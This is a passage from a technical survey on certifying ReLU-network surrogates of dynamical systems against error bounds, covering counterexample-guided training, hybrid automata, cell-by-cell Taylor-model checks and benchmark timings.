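The third query no longer contains f. A ReLU network is linear as long as each neuron stays on or stays off, so the surrogate loop consists of linear pieces. In the running example there are two:

- x′ = 0.25 − 0.25x + d for x up to 0.5
- x′ = 0.75x − 0.25 + d above that

Abate and colleagues turn their surrogates into hybrid automata, which switch between modes with different dynamics. They compute the reachable sets with SpaceEx, a tool built for automata with linear dynamics. A network with 12 neurons could have 4,096 on-off patterns, but their surrogate for a steam governor had only 29 modes, because most patterns never occur in X.

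*Closing the Loop* (2026) divides other closed-loop verifiers into two families. Propagative tools, such as Flow*, push sets of states forwards in time, and combinatorial tools, such as OVERT, build a mixed-integer program. Either kind can handle the third query if it allows a new disturbance at every step.

Shen and Chou (2026) answer a version of this query without proving that the learned model is close to the real system. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, they compute reachable sets for robots whose dynamics model and controller may both be networks, quickly enough to use the sets during planning. They allow for an uncertain starting state, but not for a new model error at each step. They state that their guarantees are "with respect to the learned dynamics" and suggest adding error bounds estimated from data. In their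 experiments, real trajectories stayed close to the computed sets, which is encouraging but does not guarantee that other trajectories will.

### What an "unsafe" answer means

The converse of the theorem doesn't hold. The true error at a given state is one fixed value, but the solver may use any disturbance up to ε, so the surrogate loop has trajectories that the real system can't follow.

Suppose the requirement in the running example were that the next state never exceeds 0.52. From x = 1 the surrogate loop can reach 0.53125, so a solver would report a violation. But N has no error at x = 1 and the real system goes to 0.5, so the counterexample is spurious.

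Engineers can check whether a safety counterexample is real by running the true system from the starting state the solver returned. If the system reaches an unsafe state, the controller is unsafe. Otherwise, the result is unknown, because a different starting state might still lead to a real violation. Engineers can then train a more accurate surrogate or prove a tighter bound for the existing one. A counterexample to closeness is less worrying, since it shows only that this surrogate does not meet this ε.

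### Bounds that differ by cell or output

A single ε applies the worst error in X to every state. Mathiesen and colleagues point out that each cell could have its own bound, which makes the disturbance depend on the state. Per-cell bounds are enough to prove the requirement of 0.52. On the cell [0.9, 1], the surrogate's error is at most 0.02, so the next state is at most 0.5 + 0.02 = 0.52. On the rest of X, the prediction is at most 0.425, so even adding the full error of 0.03125 gives at most about 0.456. However, the solver for the surrogate loop then has to track which cell the state is in.

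The error bound can also vary continuously. *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2021) uses a bound that grows with distance from the training points, so the planner can use a tighter bound near the data, where the model is more accurate.

Separate bounds for each output make sense when the outputs have different units. One of Mathiesen and colleagues' test systems is a spacecraft whose state includes a distance, an angle and a mass, so an error of 0.01 means something different for each. The sign of the error can also matter. The surrogate in the running example is never too low, so its disturbance is never positive, and a bound that included this limit would give the true maximum of 0.5.

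### Actions as inputs

In the running example the control is simply added to f(x), but in many systems the effect of an action depends on the state. The surrogate then needs both as inputs, and closeness becomes

‖f(x, u) − N(x, u)‖ ≤ ε for every x in X and every u in U,

where U is the set of allowed actions. This makes the search space larger. The spacecraft has five state variables and two controls, so the solver has to search seven dimensions. Mathiesen and colleagues certified its surrogate in 94.51 seconds, while dReal reached its one-hour limit.

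In return, the error bound holds for any controller whose actions stay in U, so engineers can retrain the controller without proving closeness again, as long as they make sure its actions stay in U. Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022) do this in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* by ending the controller with a function whose output is limited to the range of the motors. Engineers can instead prove closeness only for the actions that one particular controller takes. That search has fewer dimensions, but they must repeat it whenever the controller changes.

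### Properties that depend on slopes

Two functions can have similar values but quite different slopes. The slope determines whether a loop is contracting, meaning that any two trajectories move closer together by at least a fixed factor at each step. In the running example, the surrogate loop without disturbances is contracting because its slope is never steeper than 0.75. The true loop is not contracting on X, because its slope rises to 1 at x = 1, where nearby states hardly approach each other. An error bound of 0.03125 on the values is not enough to detect this difference.

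A proof of contraction therefore needs a second closeness query for the Jacobian, which is the matrix of slopes of each output with respect to each input. Verifiers can bound the network's Jacobian. *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (2025) computes intervals for it by multiplying the network's weight matrices with bounds on the slopes of its neurons, and α,β-CROWN can include the Jacobian calculation in its computation graph. The solver then has to compare these bounds with the slopes of f.

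Stability proofs can sometimes avoid this. In continuous time, a common method is to find a function V that decreases along trajectories, which requires ∇V(x)·f(x, u) to be negative. This condition uses the slopes of V but only the values of f. Zhou and colleagues prove the stronger condition ∇V·N < −β for the surrogate N. If the Euclidean norm of ∇V is at most M and that of the surrogate's error is less than β/M, replacing N with f adds less than β, so ∇V·f is still negative.

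The margin condition cannot hold at the equilibrium, where V has its minimum and ∇V is zero, so the product cannot be less than −β. Zhou and colleagues exclude a small ball around this point from the solver's check and assume that the system's linear approximation there is known. A constant error bound makes some such gap unavoidable. In the running example without disturbances, the surrogate loop settles at 0.2, while the real one settles near 0.177.

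## Training a surrogate and checking it with a constraint solver

A closeness query can show that a surrogate is not accurate enough. In 2022, Abate and colleagues used the counterexamples from such queries to train a better one. Their method trains a network, checks it with a constraint solver, and trains it further on states where the check failed. Later work still follows this outline, but faster ways of checking closeness have since appeared, so the 2022 timings are now mainly of historical interest.

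### The counterexample-guided loop

Computer scientists call the general technique counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS. For a surrogate, it has five steps:

1. Sample states uniformly from X and compute f at each one.
2. Train a ReLU network on the samples by gradient descent.
3. Find the largest error on the samples and set ε somewhat above it.
4. Ask the solver for a state in X where the error exceeds ε.
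5. If the solver proves that no such state exists, stop. If it returns one, add it to the samples along with other states nearby, and go back to step 2.

An engineer can also fix ε in advance and train until the error at every sample is below a stricter target.

The margin in step 3 matters because the largest error usually lies between the samples. Suppose training on the states 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 has produced the surrogate N from the running example. Its largest error on these samples is 0.03, at 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8. The check fails with ε = 0.03 because the error exceeds 0.03 everywhere between 0.2 and 0.3 and between 0.7 and 0.8. A margin of 10% gives ε = 0.033, which holds on all of X because the true maximum error is 0.03125. A larger margin makes the error bound easier to prove, but the safety proof must then allow for a larger disturbance.

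The loop is not guaranteed to end. A function with two straight pieces can't approximate x²/2 on X = [0, 1] with an error below 1/64, or about 0.0156, because one piece has to cover at least half of X and the best line on an interval of length h has a maximum error of h²/16. With ε = 0.015 and a surrogate of this size, the solver would keep returning counterexamples until the engineer chose a larger network.

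Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) report one complete run in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*. Their network had 16 neurons and represented a reachable set instead of a transition function, but they trained and checked it in the same loop. Training took 837 seconds, and the solver then certified an error bound of 0.30 in 1,367 seconds. When they lowered the bound to 0.27, the solver found a counterexample in 22 seconds. They trained for another 181 seconds with a tenth of the samples near the counterexample. The solver then certified 0.27 in 2,735 seconds and 0.243 in 5,537 seconds. At 0.2187 it found another counterexample. Further training could not bring even the sampled error below that value, so they kept 0.243. Finding a counterexample was much faster than proving that none existed, because a proof has to cover the whole region.

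### What dReal's answers mean

The solver dReal is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which determines whether any values of the variables satisfy a formula.

No algorithm can do this exactly for every formula that contains a sine. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, therefore proposed a slightly easier problem, in which the solver may give either of two answers:

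- **unsat:** the formula has no solution.
- **δ-sat:** the formula has a solution if each constraint may be off by a small tolerance δ.

They proved that an algorithm can always give a correct answer of this kind when the variables have bounded ranges. In practice the solver uses interval arithmetic to discard boxes that can't contain a solution, and splits the boxes that remain.

An "unsat" answer is exact, so it proves the error bound. According to its documentation, dReal can also write out a proof of this answer for a separate program to check. A "δ-sat" answer may be spurious. The default tolerance is 0.001, so if an engineer checked ε = 0.0315 in the running example, dReal could return x = 0.25, where the error is only 0.03125. The engineer can detect the false counterexample by computing the error at that state, then choose a smaller tolerance or a slightly larger ε. At ε = 0.033,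 the true maximum is more than 0.001 below the bound, so dReal must return "unsat".

### Average error and worst-case error

The loss function is the quantity that training minimizes. Abate and colleagues added up the errors on all samples:

loss = Σ ‖f(s) − N(s)‖₂,

where ‖·‖₂ is the Euclidean length. (They describe this as the mean square error, although the formula does not square the errors.) The certificate depends on the largest error, and the network with the lowest average error is often not the one with the lowest maximum.

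Training the running example's surrogate, N, on average error alone would lead to an error bound 50% larger than necessary. N is never too low, so subtracting a suitable constant from its output improves it. Subtracting 0.0234 gives the lowest average error, 0.0078, but a maximum error of 0.0234. Subtracting only 0.0156 raises the average to 0.0095 and lowers the maximum to 0.0156.

Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate (2023), in *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction*, kept the average for training by gradient descent because the maximum is not differentiable everywhere. Mathiesen and colleagues later included both:

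loss = (average error) + λ · (largest error in the batch), with λ = 0.001.

The largest error has no gradient where two samples tie for it, but gradient descent can still work there, as it does at the kink in a ReLU. Solanki and colleagues gave the term much more weight, with λ = 0.1 for most of training and 0.3 at the end.

Mathiesen and colleagues say that the extra term greatly reduces the number of samples needed, which is a little surprising given its small weight. In the running example, λ = 0.001 would leave the best shift almost unchanged, while λ = 0.3 would reduce the maximum error from 0.0234 to 0.0180. But that example has only one adjustable number, so it may be a poor guide to networks with thousands.

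### From a ReLU network to a hybrid automaton

A ReLU network automatically divides its input space into pieces. Within each piece, the same neurons are active, meaning that they pass their input on instead of outputting 0, so the network is affine (linear plus a constant) there.

On X, we can write the running surrogate as a network with two hidden neurons:

N(x) = 0.25·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(x − 0.5).

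The first ReLU changes nothing because x is never negative on X. Let c₁ and c₂ be 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. Then

N(x) = 0.25·c₁·x + 0.5·c₂·(x − 0.5),

and there are four possible patterns:

| Pattern (c₁, c₂) | Condition on x | N(x) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 | 0.25x |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 0.75x − 0.25 |
| (0, 0) | x = 0 only | 0 |
| (0, 1) | impossible, since x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5 | none |

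Only the first two patterns cover an interval, so the surrogate has two affine pieces.

The same calculation works for any network with one hidden layer. If W₁ and b₁ are the weights and biases of the hidden layer and W₂ and b₂ those of the output, a pattern c gives

N(x) = A·x + b, with A = W₂ diag(c) W₁ and b = W₂ diag(c) b₁ + b₂.

The matrix diag(c) sets the contribution of every inactive neuron to zero. With several state variables, the condition for each neuron restricts the state to one side of a plane, and the conditions together define a polyhedron. In deeper networks, the conditions for later layers apply to the outputs of earlier ones. Under a fixed pattern, those outputs are affine functions of x, so substituting them turns each condition into one on x.

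Each polyhedron becomes one mode of the hybrid automaton. While the state is in that polyhedron, it follows

ẋ = A·x + b + d, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

The automaton also needs a list of possible switches between modes. Strictly, two modes need a switch only if their polyhedra share a face that some trajectory crosses. Abate and colleagues used a faster test that allows a switch whenever two polyhedra share a corner. The extra switches can add trajectories but can't remove any, so the method stays sound. The test relies on continuous time, because in a discrete-time system the state can jump between polyhedra that don't touch.

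They then computed the automaton's reachable sets with SpaceEx, and a safe result carried over to the original system.

### Finding the patterns that occur

A network with H hidden neurons has 2^H possible patterns. A linear program can test whether a pattern occurs in X by checking whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution. The network for the jet engine model, one of the test systems, had 26 neurons, so testing every pattern would have taken about 67 million linear programs.

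Abate and colleagues searched a tree instead. The search starts with all of X and considers one neuron at a time. For each neuron, it solves two linear programs to check whether the neuron can be active, and whether it can be inactive, somewhere in the current polyhedron. If only one state is possible, the search fixes the neuron in that state. If both are possible, it follows one branch to the end and returns to the other later. The search therefore skips every pattern that begins with an impossible combination of states.

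Every branch that survives leads to at least one pattern that occurs, so if M patterns occur, the search visits at most M·H nodes and solves at most 2·M·H linear programs. The jet engine network had eight modes, so its search solves at most 416 linear programs.

This works only if few patterns occur. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020), which finds the polyhedra by moving from each one to its neighbors, suggests estimating the number of patterns as the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs. For the steam governor, with 12 neurons and three state variables, the estimate is 1,728, far above the 29 that occurred. The estimate grows quickly as state variables are added, so the search becomes much harder. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that counting the pieces is hard in general.

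### The 2022 comparison with Flow*

Abate and colleagues compared their method with the Taylor-model tool Flow*. The table gives times in seconds. The last three columns show how long the surrogate method spent on training, certification and computing reachable sets, excluding overheads such as building the automaton.

| Model | Flow* | Surrogate, total | Modes | Training | Certification | Reachable sets |
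|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 1.3 | 215 | 8 | 19 | 194 | 1.8 |
| Steam governor | 62 | 219 | 29 | 42 | 177 | 0.5 |
| Exponential | failed after 1,034 | 308 | 12 | 27 | 278 | 3.3 |
| Water tank | no result | 49 | 6 | 48 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Non-Lipschitz 1 | no result | 19 | 12 | 13 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | no result | 59 | 32 | 31 | 15 | 5.1 |

The surrogate method proved all six models safe. Flow* could handle only two of them, and the surrogate method was slower on both, taking about 165 times as long on the jet engine and three and a half times as long on the steam governor. Abate and colleagues call the surrogate method's performance comparable to that of Flow*, which seems too favorable for those two models.

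It did better on the other four. The exponential model contains the term sin(e^(y³+1)), and the error in Flow*'s sets blew up before the end of the time horizon, even with polynomials of order 30. The last three models contain square or cube roots whose slope becomes infinite at 0. Abate and colleagues write that Flow* could not handle two models of this kind, but their table also shows no result for the water tank, which Edwards and colleagues later counted among them. These results show an advantage only over Taylor models, since piecewise-linear bounds can also handle a square root at 0.

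Certification took most of the time on the first three models, but each surrogate needs it only once. Checking another starting set for the steam governor would take about half a second with the surrogate and perhaps a minute with Flow*, so the surrogate would be faster overall from the fourth check onwards. For the jet engine, the surrogate would remain slower however many sets were checked, because computing the reachable sets alone took longer than the whole proof in Flow*.

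### Comparison with a regular mesh

An older way to get affine pieces is to divide X into equal triangles (or tetrahedra in three dimensions), compute f at the corners, and interpolate between them. The surrogate in the running example is a one-dimensional version, with corners at 0, 0.5 and 1. A standard formula bounds the error using the size of the pieces and the largest second derivative of f. For the running example, the bound is 0.5²/8 = 0.03125, which equals the largest actual error because the second derivative of x²/2 is 1 everywhere.

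Abate and colleagues compared such meshes with trained surrogates, using ten training runs for each network size. The surrogate columns give averages over the successful runs.

| Model | Mesh: pieces | Mesh: error bound | Surrogate: pieces | Surrogate: error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 8 | 1.33 | 9 | 0.11 |
| Jet engine | 128 | 0.083 | 61 | 0.058 |
| Steam governor | 24 | 3.58 | 27 | 0.27 |
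| Steam governor | 192 | 0.89 | 236 | 0.18 |
| Exponential | 8 | 13.7 | 9 | 0.29 |
| Exponential | 128 | 0.86 | 75 | 0.15 |

The surrogates had lower error bounds than the mesh, with a similar or smaller number of pieces. Training can make the pieces small where f curves sharply and large elsewhere, while the pieces of this mesh are all the same size. But building a mesh always works, while only half of the runs with the smallest network for the exponential model succeeded within the 300-second time limit.

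Part of the difference also comes from how the bounds were computed. The mesh formula applies the largest second derivative in X to every piece, while dReal checks the actual error. For the exponential model, the only nonlinear output lies between −2 and 1, and so does any interpolation between its values. The mesh error is therefore at most 3, although the formula gives a bound of 13.7. A solver would probably have certified much tighter bounds for the meshes too.

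Very fine meshes eventually give a smaller error, since halving the edges divides the bound by four. By that formula, 512 triangles would give a bound of about 0.02 for the jet engine. Abate and colleagues accept this but point out that SpaceEx could not handle so many modes.

### Step functions and sigmoids

Edwards and colleagues tried two other kinds of network. In the first, the last hidden layer consists of step functions, which output 0 or 1, so the surrogate is constant on each piece of the input space. Constants are easy to analyze but inaccurate. On [0.5, 1], the best constant for x²/2 is off by up to 0.1875, six times the error of N. Step functions also have zero slope almost everywhere, which rules out gradient descent. Edwards and colleagues instead used particle swarm optimization, in which many candidate networks move towards the best ones found so far. It needs no gradients,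 so it could minimize the largest sampled error directly.

The second kind uses sigmoids, which are smooth versions of the step function. The surrogate then has a single mode with nonlinear dynamics. Because its slope is finite everywhere, Flow* can analyze the surrogate even where it can't analyze f.

The table gives averages over ten runs for the Non-Lipschitz 2 model, with times in seconds. The error bound is the sum over both outputs, and the reachable sets cover one second of the system's motion.

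| Network | Error bound | Modes | Training | Certification | Reachable sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step functions | 1.97 | 73 | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| ReLU | 0.12 | 24 | 54 | 23 | 4 |
| Sigmoid | 0.08 | 1 | 65 | 37 | 266 |

ReLU networks look like the best compromise here. Step functions were the fastest overall, but their error bound was about 16 times larger. Sigmoids were slightly more accurate but made the analysis much slower.

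Edwards and colleagues also certified a separate error bound for each mode. For ReLU networks on this model, this cut the average error from 0.14 to 0.07 and added about two seconds to certification. SpaceEx finished six of ten runs instead of three.

In another experiment, the system's dynamics were already a neural network with three hidden layers. Flow* took 205 seconds to analyze this network directly, while training, certifying and analyzing a ReLU surrogate took 18 seconds on average. The reachable sets computed with the surrogate were coarser because they had to account for its approximation error.

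### Solver cost and the number of modes

Abate and colleagues name two limits of their method. One is that the computation needed for the closeness check can grow exponentially with the size of the formula. In 2025, Mathiesen and colleagues timed dReal on networks of different sizes. For the six models from 2022, with networks as small as the original ones, each check took less than 40 seconds. With three layers of 64 neurons, dReal reached the one-hour limit on eight of ten models and finished the other two, each with only one state variable. The larger networks also had to meet tighter bounds (0.012 instead of 0.039 for the jet engine), so their size was not the only reason for the longer times.

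More state variables make the check harder too. The largest system Edwards and colleagues tested was a model of connected water tanks with six variables. Certifying it took 323 seconds on average and almost half an hour in the slowest successful run. Five of its six equations are linear, so a more typical six-variable system would probably be harder to certify.

The other limit is the number of modes. Abate and colleagues note that models for hybrid-automaton tools rarely have more than a hundred modes. For the steam governor, going from 10 to 20 neurons increased the average number of pieces from 27 to 236 but reduced the error bound only from 0.27 to 0.18. An engineer who needs a much smaller error bound can end up with an automaton with too many modes for SpaceEx to analyze.

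Later methods avoid each of these limits. Shen and Chou compute reachable sets without listing modes. They describe the current states by a linear function of a few parameters plus an interval and enclose the network's output between two parallel linear functions. The result has the same form as the input, so they can repeat the step. But their method leaves out the surrogate's error, so it can't directly replace SpaceEx here. To reduce computation, Mathiesen and colleagues check closeness cell by cell without dReal.

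## Certifying the error bound cell by cell

dReal is slow on larger surrogates because it has to handle the nonlinear terms of f and the neurons of N in one formula, so Mathiesen and colleagues separate the two. On a small enough cell, f is nearly linear, so they replace it there with a linear function and a proven limit on the difference. The remaining question involves only a network and a linear function, which solvers built for ReLU networks can answer. If the limit is too loose to settle the question, they divide the cell and try again. This is branch and bound applied to the closeness query.

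### The linear model and its remainder

Let c be the center of a cell. The first-order Taylor expansion of f at c is the linear function

T(x) = f(c) + J(c)·(x − c),

where J(c) is the Jacobian of f at c. T equals f at the center and usually drifts away from it towards the edges. For each output j, the method computes a remainder interval [Rⱼ⁻, Rⱼ⁺] such that

Tⱼ(x) + Rⱼ⁻ ≤ fⱼ(x) ≤ Tⱼ(x) + Rⱼ⁺ for every x in the cell.

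This is a Taylor model of degree one. If f is twice differentiable and M bounds the norm of its Hessian in the cell, the remainder is at most ½M‖x − c‖₂² in magnitude. Bounding the remainder one elementary operation at a time often gives a tighter interval. Where an operation is convex, its tangent lies below it, so the remainder is never negative and is largest at one end of the input range. Where the operation is concave, the signs are reversed. This rule uses the slope only at the center, so it also works for √x on a cell that touches 0, where the slope is infinite.

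A network verifier then searches the cell for a state that satisfies either of these inequalities:

- Tⱼ(x) + Rⱼ⁺ − Nⱼ(x) ≥ ε (the network may be too low)
- Nⱼ(x) − Tⱼ(x) − Rⱼ⁻ ≥ ε (the network may be too high)

Suppose that no state in the cell satisfies either inequality for any output. Since fⱼ(x) is at most Tⱼ(x) + Rⱼ⁺, the failure of the first inequality implies that fⱼ(x) − Nⱼ(x) < ε. The failure of the second likewise implies that Nⱼ(x) − fⱼ(x) < ε, so the error bound holds on the whole cell. If it holds on every cell of a partition of X, it holds on X.

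Everything in these inequalities except the network is linear in x. Mathiesen and colleagues use Marabou, a solver for ReLU networks that extends the simplex algorithm for linear programs. They chose it because it accepts conditions linking a network's inputs to its outputs, which most network verifiers don't support directly. However, they consider the choice of solver secondary.

### One cell and two cells in the running example

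The partition starts with all of X = [0, 1] as a single cell. At the cell's center, 0.5, x²/2 has value 0.125 and slope 0.5.

- Linear model: T(x) = 0.125 + 0.5(x − 0.5) = 0.5x − 0.125
- Remainder: x²/2 − T(x) = (x − 0.5)²/2, which lies in [0, 0.125]
- Network too low: T(x) + 0.125 − N(x) = 0.5x − N(x). This is 0.25x up to x = 0.5 and 0.25 − 0.25x after that, so it is at most 0.125, at x = 0.5.
- Network too high: N(x) − T(x) − 0 = N(x) − 0.5x + 0.125. This is 0.125 − 0.25x up to x = 0.5 and 0.25x − 0.125 after that, so it is at most 0.125, at x = 0 and x = 1.

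With one cell, the proven error bound is therefore 0.125, four times the true maximum. Splitting X at 0.5 gives a cell [0, 0.5] with center 0.25, on which N(x) = 0.25x.

- Linear model: T(x) = 0.03125 + 0.25(x − 0.25) = 0.25x − 0.03125
- Remainder: (x − 0.25)²/2, which lies in [0, 0.03125]
- Network too low: (0.25x − 0.03125) + 0.03125 − 0.25x = 0
- Network too high: 0.25x − (0.25x − 0.03125) − 0 = 0.03125

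On [0.5, 1], the center is 0.75 and N(x) = 0.75x − 0.25.

- Linear model: T(x) = 0.28125 + 0.75(x − 0.75) = 0.75x − 0.28125
- Remainder: (x − 0.75)²/2, which lies in [0, 0.03125]
- Network too low: (0.75x − 0.28125) + 0.03125 − (0.75x − 0.25) = 0
- Network too high: (0.75x − 0.25) − (0.75x − 0.28125) − 0 = 0.03125

Both cells give 0.03125, or 1/32, which is the true maximum error. The zeros also prove that the surrogate is never too low. Two cells are enough here because N is parallel to the tangent on each. With most surrogates the two slopes differ, and the bound only approaches the true maximum as the cells shrink.

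Setting ε to exactly 1/32 would make the method split cells forever, though. The inequalities use "≥", so the solver would return x = 0.25, where the error equals ε without exceeding it. The method would treat this counterexample as spurious and split the cell, but one of the new cells would still contain x = 0.25 and would be split in turn. Any slightly larger ε, such as 0.033, avoids the problem.

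### When to split a cell

One of the two reasons to split a cell is that its remainder interval is wider than ε, which the method can detect before running the network verifier. With ε = 0.033, the interval for the whole of X is 0.125 wide, so the method splits X immediately. Each half has an interval 0.03125 wide and passes this check.

This rule is slightly stricter than necessary. At any state, the left-hand sides of the two inequalities add up to Rⱼ⁺ − Rⱼ⁻. If this width is 2ε or more, at least one of them must reach ε, so the check must fail. If the width is between ε and 2ε, the check might succeed, but the method splits the cell anyway.

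The method also splits a cell when the solver returns a spurious counterexample. To check a returned state, the method computes f and N there. If they differ by more than ε, the counterexample is genuine and the method records it. Otherwise it is spurious, because the linear model was too loose. Suppose ε = 0.03 in the running example, which is slightly too small. The first rule cuts X into quarters. On [0, 0.25], where T(x) = 0.125x − 0.0078, the solver might return x = 0.18, because N(0.18) − T(0.18) is 0.0303, which exceeds ε. But the true error at 0.18 is only 0.0288, so this counterexample is spurious. After further splits, the solver would return a state close to 0.25, where the true error does exceed 0.03.

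Cells are small only where f curves sharply. For the water tank, where the level x changes at a rate of 1.5 − √x, the test used depths from 0.1 to 10 and ε = 0.007. To pass the first rule, a cell can be at most about 0.1 wide at the shallow end but can be more than 2 wide at the deep end.

### Choosing the axis and separating the outputs

With several state variables, the method also needs a rule for choosing which side of the box to cut. For the given output, it lists the inputs that appear in nonlinear terms. It then moves the center a small distance along each of these axes in turn, compares T with f at the new point, and gives priority to the axis with the largest error.

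The jet engine model shows why this matters. Its equations are

ẋ = −y − 1.5x² − 0.5x³ − 0.1 and ẏ = 3x − y,

with both variables between −1 and 1. In the first equation y appears only in a linear term, so cutting along y would not reduce the remainder. With ε = 0.012 and an exact remainder, 14 strips along x pass the first rule. The narrowest are 0.125 wide, and a grid of squares of that size would have 256 cells. The second equation is linear, so its remainder is zero and the first rule never splits a cell for it.

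This saving is only possible because the method checks each output separately. If it checked them together, a cut that one output needed would also divide the cells for all the others. Each cell's check is independent of the others, so several processor cores can take cells from a shared stack and work in parallel.

Moving along one axis at a time misses some kinds of curvature. The first-order Taylor expansion of a product xy is exact when only x or only y changes, but not when both do. Mathiesen and colleagues therefore relax the priority order so that the method eventually splits along every input that affects the network's output. A poor choice of axis slows the method but can't make the result unsound.

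A follow-up paper by Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, reports that boxes work less well when a condition couples several inputs. They checked neural barrier functions, networks that mark out a set of states a controller can keep the system inside. They used the same Taylor models but replaced the boxes with simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) and cut each one across its longest edge.

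### Timings against dReal

The water tank surrogate with three layers of 64 neurons took 0.56 seconds to certify. dReal took 458.91 seconds for the same network and the same ε, about 820 times as long. An earlier version of the paper reports 3.08 seconds for the first check and also gives times for more models, some of which are in the table, in seconds.

| Model | Hidden neurons | Cell by cell | dReal |
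|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 26 | 9.30 | 27.18 |
| Jet engine | 192 | 47.01 | over 3,600 |
| Steam governor | 12 | 12.59 | 39.37 |
| Steam governor | 192 | 160.03 | over 3,600 |
| Exponential | 28 | 9.24 | 9.99 |
| Exponential | 192 | 13.97 | over 3,600 |
| Non-Lipschitz 1 | 10 | 2.65 | 0.028 |
| Non-Lipschitz 1 | 192 | 9.52 | over 3,600 |

For the smallest networks on simple systems, dReal was faster. Mathiesen and colleagues attribute this to the time needed to translate each network into Marabou's format, which a different implementation could reduce. For larger networks, working cell by cell has a clear advantage. The exponential model took only 50% longer with 192 neurons than with 28.

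The spacecraft's time of 94.51 seconds shows that seven input dimensions need not be prohibitive, although its equations make the task easier. The angle of the orbit does not appear on the right-hand side of any equation, the rates of change of the distance and the mass are linear, and the rate of change of the angle depends on just two inputs. Only the two velocity equations, which have five and six inputs, are difficult. Mathiesen and colleagues warn that the number of cells can still grow exponentially with the number of inputs when a system is strongly coupled and nonlinear.

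### When f has no second derivative

The method needs only a linear function above f and another below it on each cell, and a Taylor expansion is one way to get them. If only a Lipschitz constant L is known, the constants f(c) ± L·r, where r is the largest radius of the cell, are valid but loose bounds. In the running example L = 1, so the Lipschitz bounds on the whole of X are 0.125 ± 0.5, a band eight times as wide as the Taylor remainder. Halving a cell halves this band but divides the Taylor remainder by four. With ε = 0.033, the Lipschitz bounds would require at least 32 cells instead of two.

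If f is a ReLU network, CROWN, the backward linear relaxation procedure that α,β-CROWN builds on, gives linear lower and upper bounds on f. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses α,β-CROWN to compute linear bounds on the dynamics in each cell and combines them with exact constraints for the ReLUs of its networks. The slopes of CROWN's two bounds generally differ from the Jacobian, which is inconvenient for planners that need a tangent and an error interval. *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control* (2026) shows how to convert the bounds into that form without losing soundness.

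### Certifying a small network against a large one

With CROWN in place of the Taylor expansion, Mathiesen and colleagues tested whether a small network can stand in for a large learned model. The system was the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system with three state variables:

ẋ = 10(y − x), ẏ = x(28 − z) − y, ż = xy − (8/3)z.

They first trained a network with five layers of 1,024 neurons (4,205,571 parameters) on simulated trajectories to predict the state 0.02 time units ahead. They then trained a second network, with five layers of 128 neurons (66,947 parameters), to reproduce the large network's outputs on states sampled uniformly from the region of interest. They did not use the original trajectories or the equations to train the small network. The large network served as f in the closeness query.

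The check certified ε = 0.6 on the whole region. It examined 3,504,327 boxes in 89 hours and 13 minutes on an ordinary eight-thread desktop processor. Each box took only about 0.09 seconds, so the long runtime came from the number of boxes. Since every split produces two boxes, about half of those examined must have been final cells. The region is 60 units wide along each axis, so the cells' sides were roughly 0.5 to 0.7 units long on average, depending on whether the count treats the three outputs separately. With cells of that size, a fourth state variable would multiply the work by about a hundred, and the check would take around a year on the same machine.

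Faster hardware and checks that need less computation could change this considerably. Vertovec and colleagues replaced Marabou with linear bounds on the network and computed them for many simplices at once on a graphics card. Their hardest benchmark needed 3,026,098 regions, nearly as many as the Lorenz test needed, but the run took only 36 minutes. The networks had only two layers of 64 neurons, so the two times are not directly comparable.

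Whether an error bound of 0.6 is useful depends on the purpose. It is 1% of the width of the region, but it applies to a single step of 0.02 time units. At the state (10, 10, 30), the coordinate that changes fastest moves by only about 0.6 in one step, so the bound there is as large as the movement the network must predict. Near some corners of the region, the state moves by more than 10 per step, so 0.6 is a modest error there. Over a longer period, the bound is too weak for most safety proofs. Even if the errors only added up, they could reach 30 units after 50 steps, which is half the width of the region. In a chaotic system, they also grow. The bound could be good enough for a check that uses only one prediction at a time. Mathiesen and colleagues report only this one value, so a smaller bound may also hold for the same pair of networks.

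The certificate also does not bound the small network's error relative to the Lorenz equations. If the large network were within some distance η of the true system everywhere, the small one would be within η + 0.6 of that system by the triangle inequality, but the test did not establish any η. The test is best read as evidence that the method can handle a reference model with millions of parameters when the state has few dimensions.

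### Bounding the difference between similar networks

Researchers who compress networks ask the same question about classifiers and other models without dynamics. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, call two networks ε-equivalent if their outputs differ by less than ε on every input in a set. Deciding whether two ReLU networks are ε-equivalent is coNP-complete. Roughly, a counterexample is easy to check, but no known algorithm can quickly prove in every case that none exists.

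Bounding each network separately and subtracting the results gives loose bounds, for the same reason that interval arithmetic gives a wide range for x − x. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) compares a network with an exact copy. Separate bounds give a difference of [−1, 1], while bounding the difference directly gives exactly 0.

The direct approach carries the difference through both networks layer by layer. Let v and v′ be the inputs to the same layer in the two networks, with weights W and W′ and biases b and b′. The difference between the layer's outputs, before the ReLU, is

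(Wv + b) − (W′v′ + b′) = W(v − v′) + (W − W′)v′ + (b − b′).

If the weights are nearly the same and the difference so far is small, every term on the right-hand side is small. For ε-equivalence, Teuber and colleagues found median speedups of more than ten times over other tools in eight of nine comparisons. The networks they compared had similar weights, as when an engineer removes some connections from a network and briefly retrains it.

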